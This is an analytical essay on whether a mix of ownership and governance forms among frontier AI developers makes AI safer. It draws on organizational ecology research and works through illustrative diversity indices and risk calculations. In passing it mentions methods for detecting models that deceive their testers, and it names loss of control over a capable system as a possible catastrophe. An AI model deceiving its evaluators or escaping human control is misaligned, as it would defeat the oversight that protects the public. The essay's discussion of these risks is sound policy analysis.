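# Does a variety of institutional forms among AI developers improve safety?

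## What kinds of organisation build advanced AI, and what would count as useful variety?

A small number of organisations build advanced AI, and they differ a good deal in ownership and purpose. Google DeepMind is part of a listed technology group. OpenAI is a company controlled by a charitable foundation. Mistral is a French start-up. A few universities and nonprofits train smaller models with public money or donations. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its institutional form means who owns, controls and funds it, and what purpose it is bound to serve.

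Whether a mixture of forms makes AI safer is disputed. The case in favour starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Developers under different owners face different pressures, so they may try different methods of testing and control, and others can copy whatever works. If every developer had the same kind of owner, all of them might neglect the same danger. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) lean towards this view. They find the evidence on the unusual structures of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic inconclusive, but see a case for experimenting further with them.

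They also give the main reason for doubt, which is that the worst AI accidents would harm everyone, so caution at one developer achieves little if its competitors press ahead. Suppose each of nine developers has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6 per cent, and a tenth developer of the same kind raises it to 9.6 per cent. To offset the risk it adds, the newcomer would have to lower the risk at each of the other nine by about a ninth, through better methods or a good example. These figures are invented and real risks are unlikely to be independent, but the dispute is about the same trade-off. Those who want more variety think that newcomers of a new kind can reduce the risk at other developers by enough to offset their own, while sceptics think they mostly add risk.

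### The forms

The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are a convenient sample of developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. A panel of seven experts graded them on safety in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

Four of them do their AI work inside a larger listed company. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google, depends on its money and data centres, and answers to managers who also run a search and advertising business. Meta trains its models within a social media company, and Alibaba Cloud is part of a Chinese e-commerce group. Elon Musk's xAI joined this group recently. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, according to *xAI 正式更名为 SpaceXAI，全新 logo 同步上路*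 (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that xAI took its new name in July.

A standalone for-profit, such as the Chinese developer Z.ai, has no parent company and no outside body guarding its mission. It has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on, so it depends on its investors and on revenue from its models. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that in American law, the norm for an ordinary corporation is to maximise shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict, although courts leave directors much room for judgement.

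A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Few such companies trade on a stock exchange, but those that do include an eyewear seller and an insurer (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The status changes little on its own. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, which will do little to stop a company that treats the public purpose as a pretext. A company can also drop the status easily. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it.

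Anthropic and OpenAI stand apart because each has a mission guardian, a body that can override investors to protect the company's stated mission. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company still elects a majority of its board (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). OpenAI's guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director of the operating company (OpenAI, *Our structure*). OpenAI is still private and ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Whether a company is listed is therefore a poor guide to its institutional form, since both listed and private companies can have a guardian.

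Public-interest labs are nonprofit, university or publicly funded developers that do not exist to make returns for investors. For instance, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. None of the nine graded companies is a public-interest lab, though OpenAI began as one in 2015. The usual explanation is a lack of money. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard as a big disadvantage when computing costs are so high.

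A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts, compute or protection for strategic reasons. The term describes a company's relation to a state, so it can apply to a company of any legal form. Mistral is an example, since the French state investment bank, Bpifrance, is among its shareholders, but its legal form is still that of a standalone for-profit. A government could also favour a unit of a listed company or a company with a mission guardian. Companies can be champions to different degrees. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. A defence contract does not make a company a champion, but it is a step in that direction that companies with quite different legal forms have been willing to take.

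One objection to sorting developers by form at all comes from Weiss, who argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that formal control of a start-up often does not match real power over it. Whoever supplies the money, computing power or technical knowledge can sway a board without holding a seat on it, and even a guardian with perfect motives may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss adds that directors of an ordinary corporation can already put safety first, provided they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run. If both points are right, a company with a guardian differs less from one without than their legal structures suggest.

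Anthropic's ownership shows why the worry is reasonable. After its listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares that carry no vote on general matters (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google also sells Anthropic computing capacity and owns a competitor. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, and that there is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure the company. Weiss argues from legal theory and common practices in start-up finance, and does not compare how developers of different forms have behaved. The argument is a reason to treat a developer's form as a first guess about its conduct, which evidence can correct.

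### Developers, forms and practices

People tend to conflate three things when they use the word "diversity": the number of developers, the variety of their institutional forms, and the variety of their safety practices, such as testing, monitoring or outside review. Each can change without the others changing.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed its institutional form but little else, at least at first. Its for-profit arm, which had capped investors' returns, became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The number of developers stayed the same. At least one important practice also continued, as the safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board still oversaw safety across all of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee in the same terms when it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to it in September 2026.

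Developers can also change their safety practices without changing their institutional form. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if its models approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Two of these companies have mission guardians, and two develop AI within larger businesses. The shift did not come about through any company entering or leaving the field or changing its legal form.

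More developers do not necessarily mean more variety. If a new start-up raised money from ordinary investors, hired from Google DeepMind and copied its rulebook, there would be one more developer but no new institutional form or practice.

Variety of practice is useful where the best method is still in doubt, for instance over how to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, but where a better method is already clear, it means that some developers aren't using it. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published and updated a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing models for severe risks and for what to do at set danger levels. The institute urged the other four to publish a full one. If they did, the nine companies would be more alike and probably safer.

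A variety of institutional forms improves safety only if several conditions all hold. Differences in ownership and control must lead developers to handle risk differently, and some of those differences must be improvements. Other developers must adopt the improvements, or the developer that made them must matter enough for its own conduct to lower the total risk. All of this must happen before the extra developers do harm of their own.

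### Practices and outcomes

Most of the evidence about developers concerns their practices, and much of it concerns only their promises. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded companies on published documents, test results and survey answers, and the institute warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Even a practice that a developer carries out is only indirect evidence of a safety outcome, meaning whether harm occurs. A company may test its models thoroughly and still miss a serious flaw, or test them carelessly and cause no harm.

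People can count some of the harms that have already happened, but tracing them to a developer's practices is hard. Reviewers for the institute criticised Anthropic over a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed many civilians. We cannot tell from the death toll alone whether a different practice at Anthropic would have prevented the strike.

The rarest and worst outcomes, such as a loss of control over a highly capable system, have not yet occurred, and their absence from a short record is weak evidence of safety. Nine companies over four years make 36 company-years. If none of them has caused a catastrophe in that time, the risk could still be as high as 8 per cent per company per year, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For the two companies with mission guardians, the same calculation over eight company-years gives an upper limit of about 31 per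 cent. These limits are too wide to support a comparison between institutional forms. The real uncertainty is greater still, because the calculation assumes a constant risk, while developers now train far more capable models than they did four years ago. A true catastrophe might also leave nobody able to compare company records. The remaining evidence comes from developers' practices and from outcomes in older industries where accidents have been frequent enough to count.

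### Measuring the variety of forms

A simple number helps to keep claims about variety honest. Sociologists know it as the Blau index and ecologists as the Simpson index. Sort the organisations into categories, take each category's share of the total, square the shares, add them up and subtract the sum from one:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of companies with the first form and k is the number of forms. D is the chance that two companies drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have different forms. It is zero when all companies have the same form and at most 0.67 when there are three forms.

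Of the nine graded companies, two have mission guardians, four develop AI inside larger companies, and three (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) are standalone. The shares are 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9, so the index is 1 − (4 + 16 + 9)/81, or 0.64. National champions are not a separate category because Mistral would then belong to two categories.

| Case | With a guardian | Inside a larger company | Standalone | Index |
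|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine companies in July 2026 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.64 |
| xAI still standalone, as before it joined SpaceX | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Both guardian companies become ordinary standalone ones | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.49 |
| One more standalone start-up | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Microsoft and Amazon added to the nine | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |

xAI's move into SpaceX leaves the index where it was, because the two larger categories merely swap sizes. An independent company disappeared into a bigger one and the measure did not register it. The loss of both guardians would bring a sharp fall with no change at all in the number of developers. Microsoft and Amazon also train general-purpose models, and to include them makes the population larger and slightly less varied.

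The index depends on how the companies are categorised. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have different powers, and someone who treated them as separate forms would get 0.67 for the same nine companies. Adding one public-interest lab to the original nine would raise the index to 0.70, however small the lab's models. The index is best for comparing the same population before and after a change, using the same categories.

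All these figures count a small start-up the same as Google DeepMind. That works for measuring how many separate attempts at safety are under way, but much less well for judging where the danger lies. For that, each company should be weighted by its compute or its AI revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies with guardians account for half of all the compute, the four inside larger companies for 45 per cent and the three standalone ones for 5 per cent. Weighting by compute then lowers the index from 0.64 to about 0.55. If the standalone companies disappeared, the weighted index would fall only to 0.50, while the unweighted index would fall from 0.64 to 0.44. Weighting makes the loss of small developers look less important and attributes most of the variety to a few large ones.

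Revenue and compute are both hard to use as weights. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, so their totals would be misleading, and companies do not always report what they earn from AI. Compute can be counted by who owns it or by who uses it. 杨 reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month for capacity at its Colossus data centre, and that Google pays SpaceX 920 million. That capacity could all be assigned to SpaceX, which owns it and has its own AI developer, or a large part of it could be assigned to Anthropic, which uses it and has a mission guardian. Counting by use seems better for questions of safety, because the developer that trains a model decides how to test it, although an owner that is also a competitor may have some say in how long that developer can keep operating.

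## What does organizational ecology say about why forms multiply or disappear?

In a 1977 paper, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked, "Why are there so many kinds of organizations?" They proposed studying populations, meaning sets of organisations that depend on the same resources and compete for them. They argued that populations change mainly through selection, as some organisations survive and grow, others fail or are absorbed by rivals, and new organisations of a different kind take their place. Most of their colleagues assumed that managers adapt their organisations to their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman accepted that this happens but doubted that it explained most of the variety. Organizational ecology grew out of their paper.

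If they are right, the mix of forms among AI developers depends less on what existing developers decide to become than on who can start a new one and which ones fail. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, point out that without new organisations, variety could only shrink as some forms lost out to others. Most new organisations take an existing form, but a few introduce a new one.

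### Why organisations are slow to change

Selection can explain most of the change in the mix of forms only if organisations rarely change themselves. Ecologists use the term structural inertia for the tendency of an organisation's core features to change more slowly than its surroundings. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, list eight causes that Hannan and Freeman gave for it. Four are internal: money sunk in equipment and specialised staff, leaders' incomplete information, people with a stake in the present arrangements, and a history that makes some options unthinkable. The other four are external: barriers to entering or leaving a line of business, the cost of learning about the outside world, the risk of losing outsiders' trust, and the possibility that a strategy that suits one organisation will fail if all of them adopt it. Internal politics can be a big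 obstacle because a reorganisation takes resources from particular departments now and promises benefits to everyone later.

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favours rigid organisations. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. According to Kelly and Amburgey (1991), standard routines and settled goals give an organisation a structure it can reproduce, but that structure is hard to alter. Trying to change the organisation's core (its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy) raises the risk of failure, so the survivors tend to be organisations that changed little. Stated goals and forms of authority cover much of what makes up an AI developer's institutional form.

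Hsu and Hannan (2005), in *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms*, report that young Silicon Valley technology companies that changed their basic approach to employing people were three times as likely to fail as those that kept it. But companies in trouble may be more inclined to change, so the trouble could explain both the change and the failure. Haveman and David describe research that allowed for this and found that change usually harmed organisations that were doing well but could help those that were doing badly.

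Age also seems to affect how organisations change, though less consistently. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, review a study of voluntary social service organisations. As these organisations aged, core features such as the sponsor changed less often, while peripheral ones such as the chief executive changed more often. But day-care centres showed no steady decline in change with age, and semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategies as they aged.

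The closest parallel to OpenAI in their review is a study of American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee. After a radical change in their environment, some nonprofit ones converted to for-profit status, and older ones took longer to convert. That delay fits the theory, but the conversions also show that an existing organisation can change its institutional form when its environment changes enough.

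### Acceptance and crowding

The best-tested part of organizational ecology is density dependence, the idea that the number of organisations in a population affects how many more appear and how many fail. The first organisation of a new kind struggles because investors are wary, suppliers and customers need the idea explained, and suitable staff are scarce. Each further example makes the form more familiar, which ecologists call legitimation. The benefit fades as numbers grow, since one more bank doesn't make banks any more familiar.

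Competition grows in the opposite way, slowly at first and then faster. Among N organisations there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of possible rivals, so five organisations make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. When there are few organisations the gain in acceptance outweighs the extra competition, and when there are many it no longer does. In *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, Carroll (1996), one of the theory's main developers, names several equations that researchers have fitted to this pattern. The simplest is the log-quadratic:

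ln(founding rate) = a + bN − cN²

Here a stands for everything apart from density, b for the strength of acceptance and c for the strength of crowding. The founding rate peaks where the slope of the curve, b − 2cN, is zero, which happens at N = b/2c. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.005, the peak is at 0.2/0.01, or 20 organisations. The failure rate falls while the form is gaining acceptance and rises once crowding has the stronger effect. The table uses the same b and c for both curves, with the signs reversed for failure, although real studies estimate the two curves separately. It shows each rate as a multiple of its value at zero density.

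| Number of organisations | Founding rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Losing a member therefore reduces foundings most when a form is rare. With these made-up values, a fall from two organisations to one cuts the founding rate by 17 per cent, while a fall from 20 to 19 cuts it by less than 1 per cent. Only two of the leading AI developers have mission guardians. If anything like this curve applies to them, the loss of one would discourage imitators far more than the loss of one ordinary start-up among many. But in Carroll's account, European car makers benefited from the acceptance that cars had won in other countries, while competing mostly with firms in their own. An American company with a guardian might likewise make the form easier to set up in France or Japan.

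The classic dataset is Hannan and Freeman's record of 633 national labour unions in the United States between 1836 and 1985. Workers started 479 of them from scratch, and the rest came from mergers and splits. Of the 633, 203 disbanded and 270 merged or were absorbed. Hannan and Freeman used a slightly different equation, in which the founding rate with N unions in existence is proportional to N^α × exp(βN²), with α positive and β negative. They estimated that the rate peaked at about 100 unions, when it was roughly twice as high as at ten. At 211 unions, the most that ever existed at once, it had fallen back to about its level at 20. The disbanding rate showed the opposite pattern, falling and then rising as the number of unions grew.

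The same study also examined competition between craft unions, which organised a single occupation, and industrial unions, which took in all the production workers at a site. As industrial unions grew more numerous, workers founded fewer craft unions, but the number of craft unions had no effect on the founding of industrial ones. One form can therefore hold back another without being held back itself. The number of unions also did not track their total membership, which began to rise sharply about 40 years after the number of unions levelled off.

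New forms seem to follow a similar curve. In *The Emergence of Organizational Forms*, Ruef (2000) studied 48 kinds of organisation in American health care from 1965 to 1994, including birthing centres and blood banks. A new form was more likely to emerge where similar forms were already numerous and large, until the field became too crowded.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the theory has held up. Carroll writes that the overwhelming majority of tests support it and attributes most of the exceptions to studies that miss a population's early years. Singh and Lumsden also found the evidence strong, but thought missing years could not explain every exception. For example, early telephone companies seem to have hurt one another's chances of survival from the start, with no initial phase in which growth in their numbers helped.

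A more basic weakness is that researchers hardly ever measure acceptance. They infer it from the rising part of the curve, which Carroll defends by pointing out that nobody can survey the attitudes of people who lived a century ago. But other causes could produce the same rise. For example, Hannan and Freeman themselves mention that existing organisations train the people who start new ones. That explanation seems at least as plausible as acceptance for AI, where few people outside the leading developers know how to train a very large model.

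### Generalists and specialists

Density dependence predicts that the number of organizations in an industry will rise and then level off, but the number often collapses instead. According to Carroll, the United States had almost 350 car makers around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945. Numbers sometimes recover, as when American brewers fell to 43 in 1983 and then passed 400 by 1995.

Carroll proposed an explanation for such recoveries, known as resource partitioning, in 1985 after studying newspapers. It applies where large organisations have lower costs and most customers want similar things. Generalists, which sell to everybody, compete mainly for these customers. The largest have the lowest costs, so the others fail or merge. The survivors focus on the mainstream and neglect customers with unusual tastes, whom small specialists then serve. As the generalists' market becomes more concentrated,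 specialists therefore start up more often and fail less. Researchers have since found this pattern in industries including winemaking, banking and integrated circuits.

In brewing, the variety this produced was large when measured by number of firms but small when measured by market share. In late 1989 Carroll and a colleague counted 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs, which sell their beer where they make it. The Blau index for these three forms is 0.59, close to its maximum of 0.67. But the two new forms together had a minimal share of the market, so an index weighted by beer sold would have been close to zero.

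The same could happen in AI. A few companies might come to dominate general-purpose models while universities, nonprofits and small firms built models for minority languages or for hospitals that must keep their data on site. A count of organisations would then show more variety, even though nearly all the most capable systems came from two or three similar companies. For the worst risks, variety matters among the developers of those systems, and resource partitioning gives no reason to expect it.

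### Why organisations grow alike

Forms can also disappear while every organisation survives, because organisations in one field can grow alike under a pressure called isomorphism. Hannan and Freeman attributed this pressure largely to competition, which removes organisations that do not suit their surroundings. In their 1983 paper *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell observed that organisations in an established field look alike, and proposed three further pressures to explain it.

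They called the first pressure coercive because it comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. A law requiring every AI developer to publish a safety plan in a set format would be an example. Mimetic pressure arises when organisations are unsure what to do and copy one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same places and carry them between employers. All three could make AI developers more alike even if none failed or merged.

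These pressures can help or harm safety, since they can spread a sound testing method or a shared blind spot. They are also difficult to identify from outside. Imitation could explain why four developers of different forms all retreated from their promises to pause and their bans on military use, but the developers may also have responded separately to the same competitors and customers.

### The value of a stock of forms

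The ecologists' main argument for preserving variety is that the future is uncertain. According to *Hannan & Freeman* (2016), a summary of the pair's 1989 book *Organizational Ecology*, a society with many forms may already have one that suits new conditions and need only move resources to it, whereas a society with few forms has to wait for somebody to invent one. Hannan had similarly suggested in 1986 that the diversity of a society's organisations affects how quickly it can adjust.

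In AI, for example, developers with public funding could keep safety research going if investors withdrew their money. If a government decided that the most capable systems should be in public hands, an existing public lab would already have staff and working procedures. A stock of different forms is valuable because nobody knows which of these things will happen, if either does.

However, the argument depends on inertia, meaning that developers cannot easily change form. If they could, there would be no need to keep spare forms, because an ordinary company could become a public-interest lab when the need arose. But strong inertia weakens another argument for variety, which rests on the hope that developers will copy whatever works. Haveman and David describe how large American brewers struggled to adopt the features that made microbreweries attractive, because drinkers did not accept a mass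 producer's beer as craft beer. If AI developers were equally rigid, a better method found at one would spread only as that developer grew and others shrank.

The two parts of the case can both hold only if form is hard to change and safety practices are easier to change. This is possible if form is a core feature of an organization and safety practices are peripheral, since core features are harder to change. A test for dangerous capabilities looks peripheral, because a company could adopt it without changing its ownership or goals. A commitment to delay a profitable product looks much closer to the core. If so, the cheapest practices should spread between forms most easily, while those that cost the most revenue may stay in the forms where they began.

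A form can survive without being safe, because selection rewards whatever keeps money and staff coming in. Hsu and Hannan stress that an organisation's fate depends on audiences, such as investors, customers and regulators, who control the resources it needs and withdraw them when it disappoints. Selection will therefore favour safety as far as these audiences notice and care about it. Researchers with scarce skills who refuse to work for a reckless developer could have some influence, as could a regulator with the power to close it down. But the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe are largely members of the public who provide no resources that a developer could lose.

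Selection is even less likely to favour safe developers when disasters are rare. Suppose that two developers start at the same size. One is careful, while the other skips tests, which lets it grow 10 per cent a year relative to its rival but exposes it to a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. The careless developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, by which time it would be 2.6 times as large as the careful one. Anyone judging by results would then probably prefer the careless developer.

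Some large organisations escape strong selection. Carroll describes the sociologist William Barnett's argument that they bundle many activities, so the successful ones can sustain others that would fail alone. An AI unit within a profitable advertising company may survive for this reason, whatever the merits of its models or its approach to safety.

So it may be reasonable to protect a form that selection would remove, but doing so costs money. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that society will urgently need a public AI developer, and that the delay while one is built from nothing would cause a loss of 100 units. A working lab that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to five units a year. If its models were so far behind that it prevented only a fifth of the loss, it would be worth one unit a year, and the money might do more good as grants for safety research elsewhere.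 The uncertainty argument is strongest for forms that are cheap to maintain and can expand quickly. Public-interest labs may not meet either condition, because training a leading model is expensive.

### From hundreds of breweries to a dozen AI developers

Ecologists usually study populations with hundreds of members over many decades. There are about a dozen frontier developers, and most of their history falls within ten years. That is too little data to estimate their founding curve. In the union study, which covered 479 foundings, the estimate of α was 0.42 with a standard error of 0.08. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of events, so with 12 foundings the error would be about 0.52, which is larger than the estimate itself.

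Adding smaller developers would help, and ecologists would insist on it anyway. They try to count every organisation that might compete, including tiny ones and those that fail, because the eventual winners are hard to recognise at the start. Carroll notes that a study of American car makers that left out those producing fewer than ten cars a year would have missed the early years of Buick and Packard. A list of frontier developers includes only those that have succeeded so far. A full population would include every organisation that has tried to train general-purpose models, probably hundreds. We would learn more from it about which forms survive but less about the few developers that pose the greatest danger. Critics have also long complained that the theory counts every member equally, and AI developers differ enormously in size.

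The concept of a form also lacks a clear definition, as Hsu and Hannan concede. They propose that a form exists when outsiders recognise a category of organisation and hold its members to shared expectations. Investors and regulators probably don't see OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust as members of one category. If they don't, the guardian form is two forms with one member each, and neither has gained much acceptance from the other's existence.

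The most serious objection is that organisations adapt more than the theory allows. *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) lists adaptation versus selection among the field's six main debates. Later research gave this objection some support. Haveman and David cite studies in which organisations benefited from diversifying after a large shift in outside conditions, or from changes that their supporters approved of and were willing to pay for. They still conclude that change generally harms organisations.

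AI developers have so far behaved more as the critics would expect. OpenAI's restructuring and xAI's move into SpaceX changed the core of each organization and altered the mix of forms without any developer closing. An ecologist could reply that inertia is weakest in young companies, as both were, and that the harm from changing may take years to appear. Investors also had good reason to welcome the end of OpenAI's cap on their returns, and that kind of support makes adaptation less dangerous.

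Hannan and Freeman set limits on their approach. *A Case Study of Family-Owned Newspapers Adapting and Surviving* (2013) quotes their view that it suits organisations that face strong inertial pressure and an uncertain future. AI developers face an uncertain future, but it is much less clear that they face strong inertial pressure.

Single events can also have a large effect on a small population, and can matter even in a large one. After allowing for density and recent foundings, Hannan and Freeman found that workers founded national unions at about half the rate after the two main American union federations merged in 1955 as in the century before 1935. Among a dozen AI developers, one law, court ruling or very large investment could easily matter more than density.

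## How have AI developers been founded, and do their founders' safety aims last?

Several leading AI developers began as a reaction against an earlier one. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 as an ordinary start-up with the unusual aim of building general AI. They already worried about the risks, and when Google bought the company in 2014, they reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

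Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and according to Weiss early supporters promised a billion dollars in donations. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founding statement, which argued that a lab with no financial obligations could better focus on benefiting people. The founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it added a for-profit arm.

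Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with five other researchers and founded Anthropic in 2021. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* attributes the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release the most capable models. The founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation and added the trust later. The investment firm Radical Ventures says they shared OpenAI's conviction that larger models would keep improving.

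Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen trace its structure, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to concerns about safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI dropped the status but continued to call itself a benefit corporation in court, when it sued OpenAI in November 2024 and again in May 2025.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after the board had tried and failed to remove Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. The company plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and says that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. Weiss thinks this may mean that the company has an unusual ownership structure. But a business model is easier to change than a charter, and investors could ask the company to change it.

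Mira Murati, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive, left in September 2024 and started Thinking Machines, reportedly as a public benefit corporation. The company sells models and tools to other businesses. Most later founders had technical complaints. Yann LeCun clashed with Meta's leaders over research direction and does not believe language models will lead to human-level AI. David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants AI to learn from its own experience.

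### How many there are, and in what form

No official register of new AI developers exists. Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026), a list that software compiled from web pages, shows 11 foundings in 2022, 24 in 2023, 25 in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to 2 September. Nearly half of the entries rest on a single web page, and some are wrong. The list dates the Canadian developer Cohere to 2022, but Radical Ventures dates it to 2019. It also counts units of Amazon and Meta as independent labs, includes 01.AI a second time under its Chinese name, and probably contains another duplicate. Without those five entries, the yearly totals are 10, 22, 25, 21 and 7.

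The jump in foundings after 2022 is probably real, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year and investors took notice. It is much less clear whether foundings peaked in 2024, because the differences are small and very young companies are easy to miss. Many of the 90 companies make robots, medical models or voice software and have no plans to compete with the frontier developers.

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new researcher-led labs that together raised 40 billion dollars in three years. It invests in several of them, so it has an interest in making the trend look important. By its figures, the labs that aim at general intelligence raised only about 15 billion of that, while the established frontier developers have raised nearly 400 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives separate figures for five of the new companies that add up to about 17 billion, so the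 15 billion figure is at least plausible.

Few founders choose an unusual legal form. In about January 2024, the news site The Information found that only four of the 96 American companies in its database of generative AI start-ups were nonprofits or benefit corporations. That was before xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. Four per cent may still be high for start-ups. Weiss cites a study that found 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, against about 50,000 venture capital investments overall, or 1.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because one figure counts companies and the other counts investments.

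A lawyer told The Information that such structures put investors off, and that most start-ups want to keep fundraising simple. Founders can also copy a model charter from the venture capitalists' trade association. According to Weiss, 85 per cent of the charters that start-ups filed in 2022 followed it. This looks like the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, with lawyers and investors passing the same form from one company to the next.

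### What the founders leave behind

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. American college fraternities, for example, appeared in three waves, and those that Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded between 1900 and 1920 to oppose discrimination still showed the influence of that origin much later. Sociologists now call this imprinting, meaning that conditions during a short formative period shape an organisation in ways that outlast those conditions.

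The best evidence on young technology companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan helped run in the 1990s. The researchers studied Silicon Valley companies that had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old. They asked founders what organisational model they had started with, and chief executives what model the company had at the time of the interview. The answers differed on what would keep employees at the company, how to choose them and how to supervise them, and five combinations of answers were common.

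| Founder's model | Why staff stay | Basis for hiring | Supervision | Companies founded on it | Still had it when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Peers | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
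| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

Only 46 of these 86 companies (53 per cent) still had the founder's model, and the typical company was about six years old. Another 70 companies began with some other combination. Founders' ideas therefore had some lasting influence, but nearly half of the companies that started with a clear model had changed it within a few years.

Changing the model seems to have raised a company's risk of failure. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) followed 154 of the companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. It is the source of the tripled failure rate that Hsu and Hannan report, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for industry, revenue and other factors. Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the model made no clear difference. The researchers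 recorded the changes before the failures occurred, so the failures cannot have caused the changes, but earlier trouble could have.

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that staff turnover averaged 13 per cent a year at the 101 companies that supplied usable figures. Turnover was higher where the model had changed, and the extra leavers seem to have been mostly long-serving employees. Their simplest equation implies turnover of about 7 per cent a year at a company that kept its model and about 21 per cent at one that changed it in all three respects. (They put the gap at only 3.9 points because they square the effect alone. The equation predicts the square root of turnover, so each prediction should be squared before one is subtracted from the other.) They could not tell when each model had changed, so high turnover may sometimes have prompted the change.

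The same mechanism could apply to AI developers' safety aims, although a model of employment is not a safety policy and none of these companies was building anything as dangerous as advanced AI. If people join a developer because of its safety mission, a retreat from that mission breaks the understanding on which they joined, and those who have been there longest have the most reason to leave. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well, since the Amodeis and Sutskever were senior figures who left after disputes that were partly about safety. But OpenAI has grown enormously, contrary to the prediction about failure.

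When the people who care most about safety leave to found a new company, they could preserve that aim among AI developers as a whole while weakening it in the organisation where it began, which has fewer people left to defend it. Someone who looked only at the new company would see more variety and miss this loss. The net effect on safety depends on how much influence those people had before they left, which outsiders can rarely judge.

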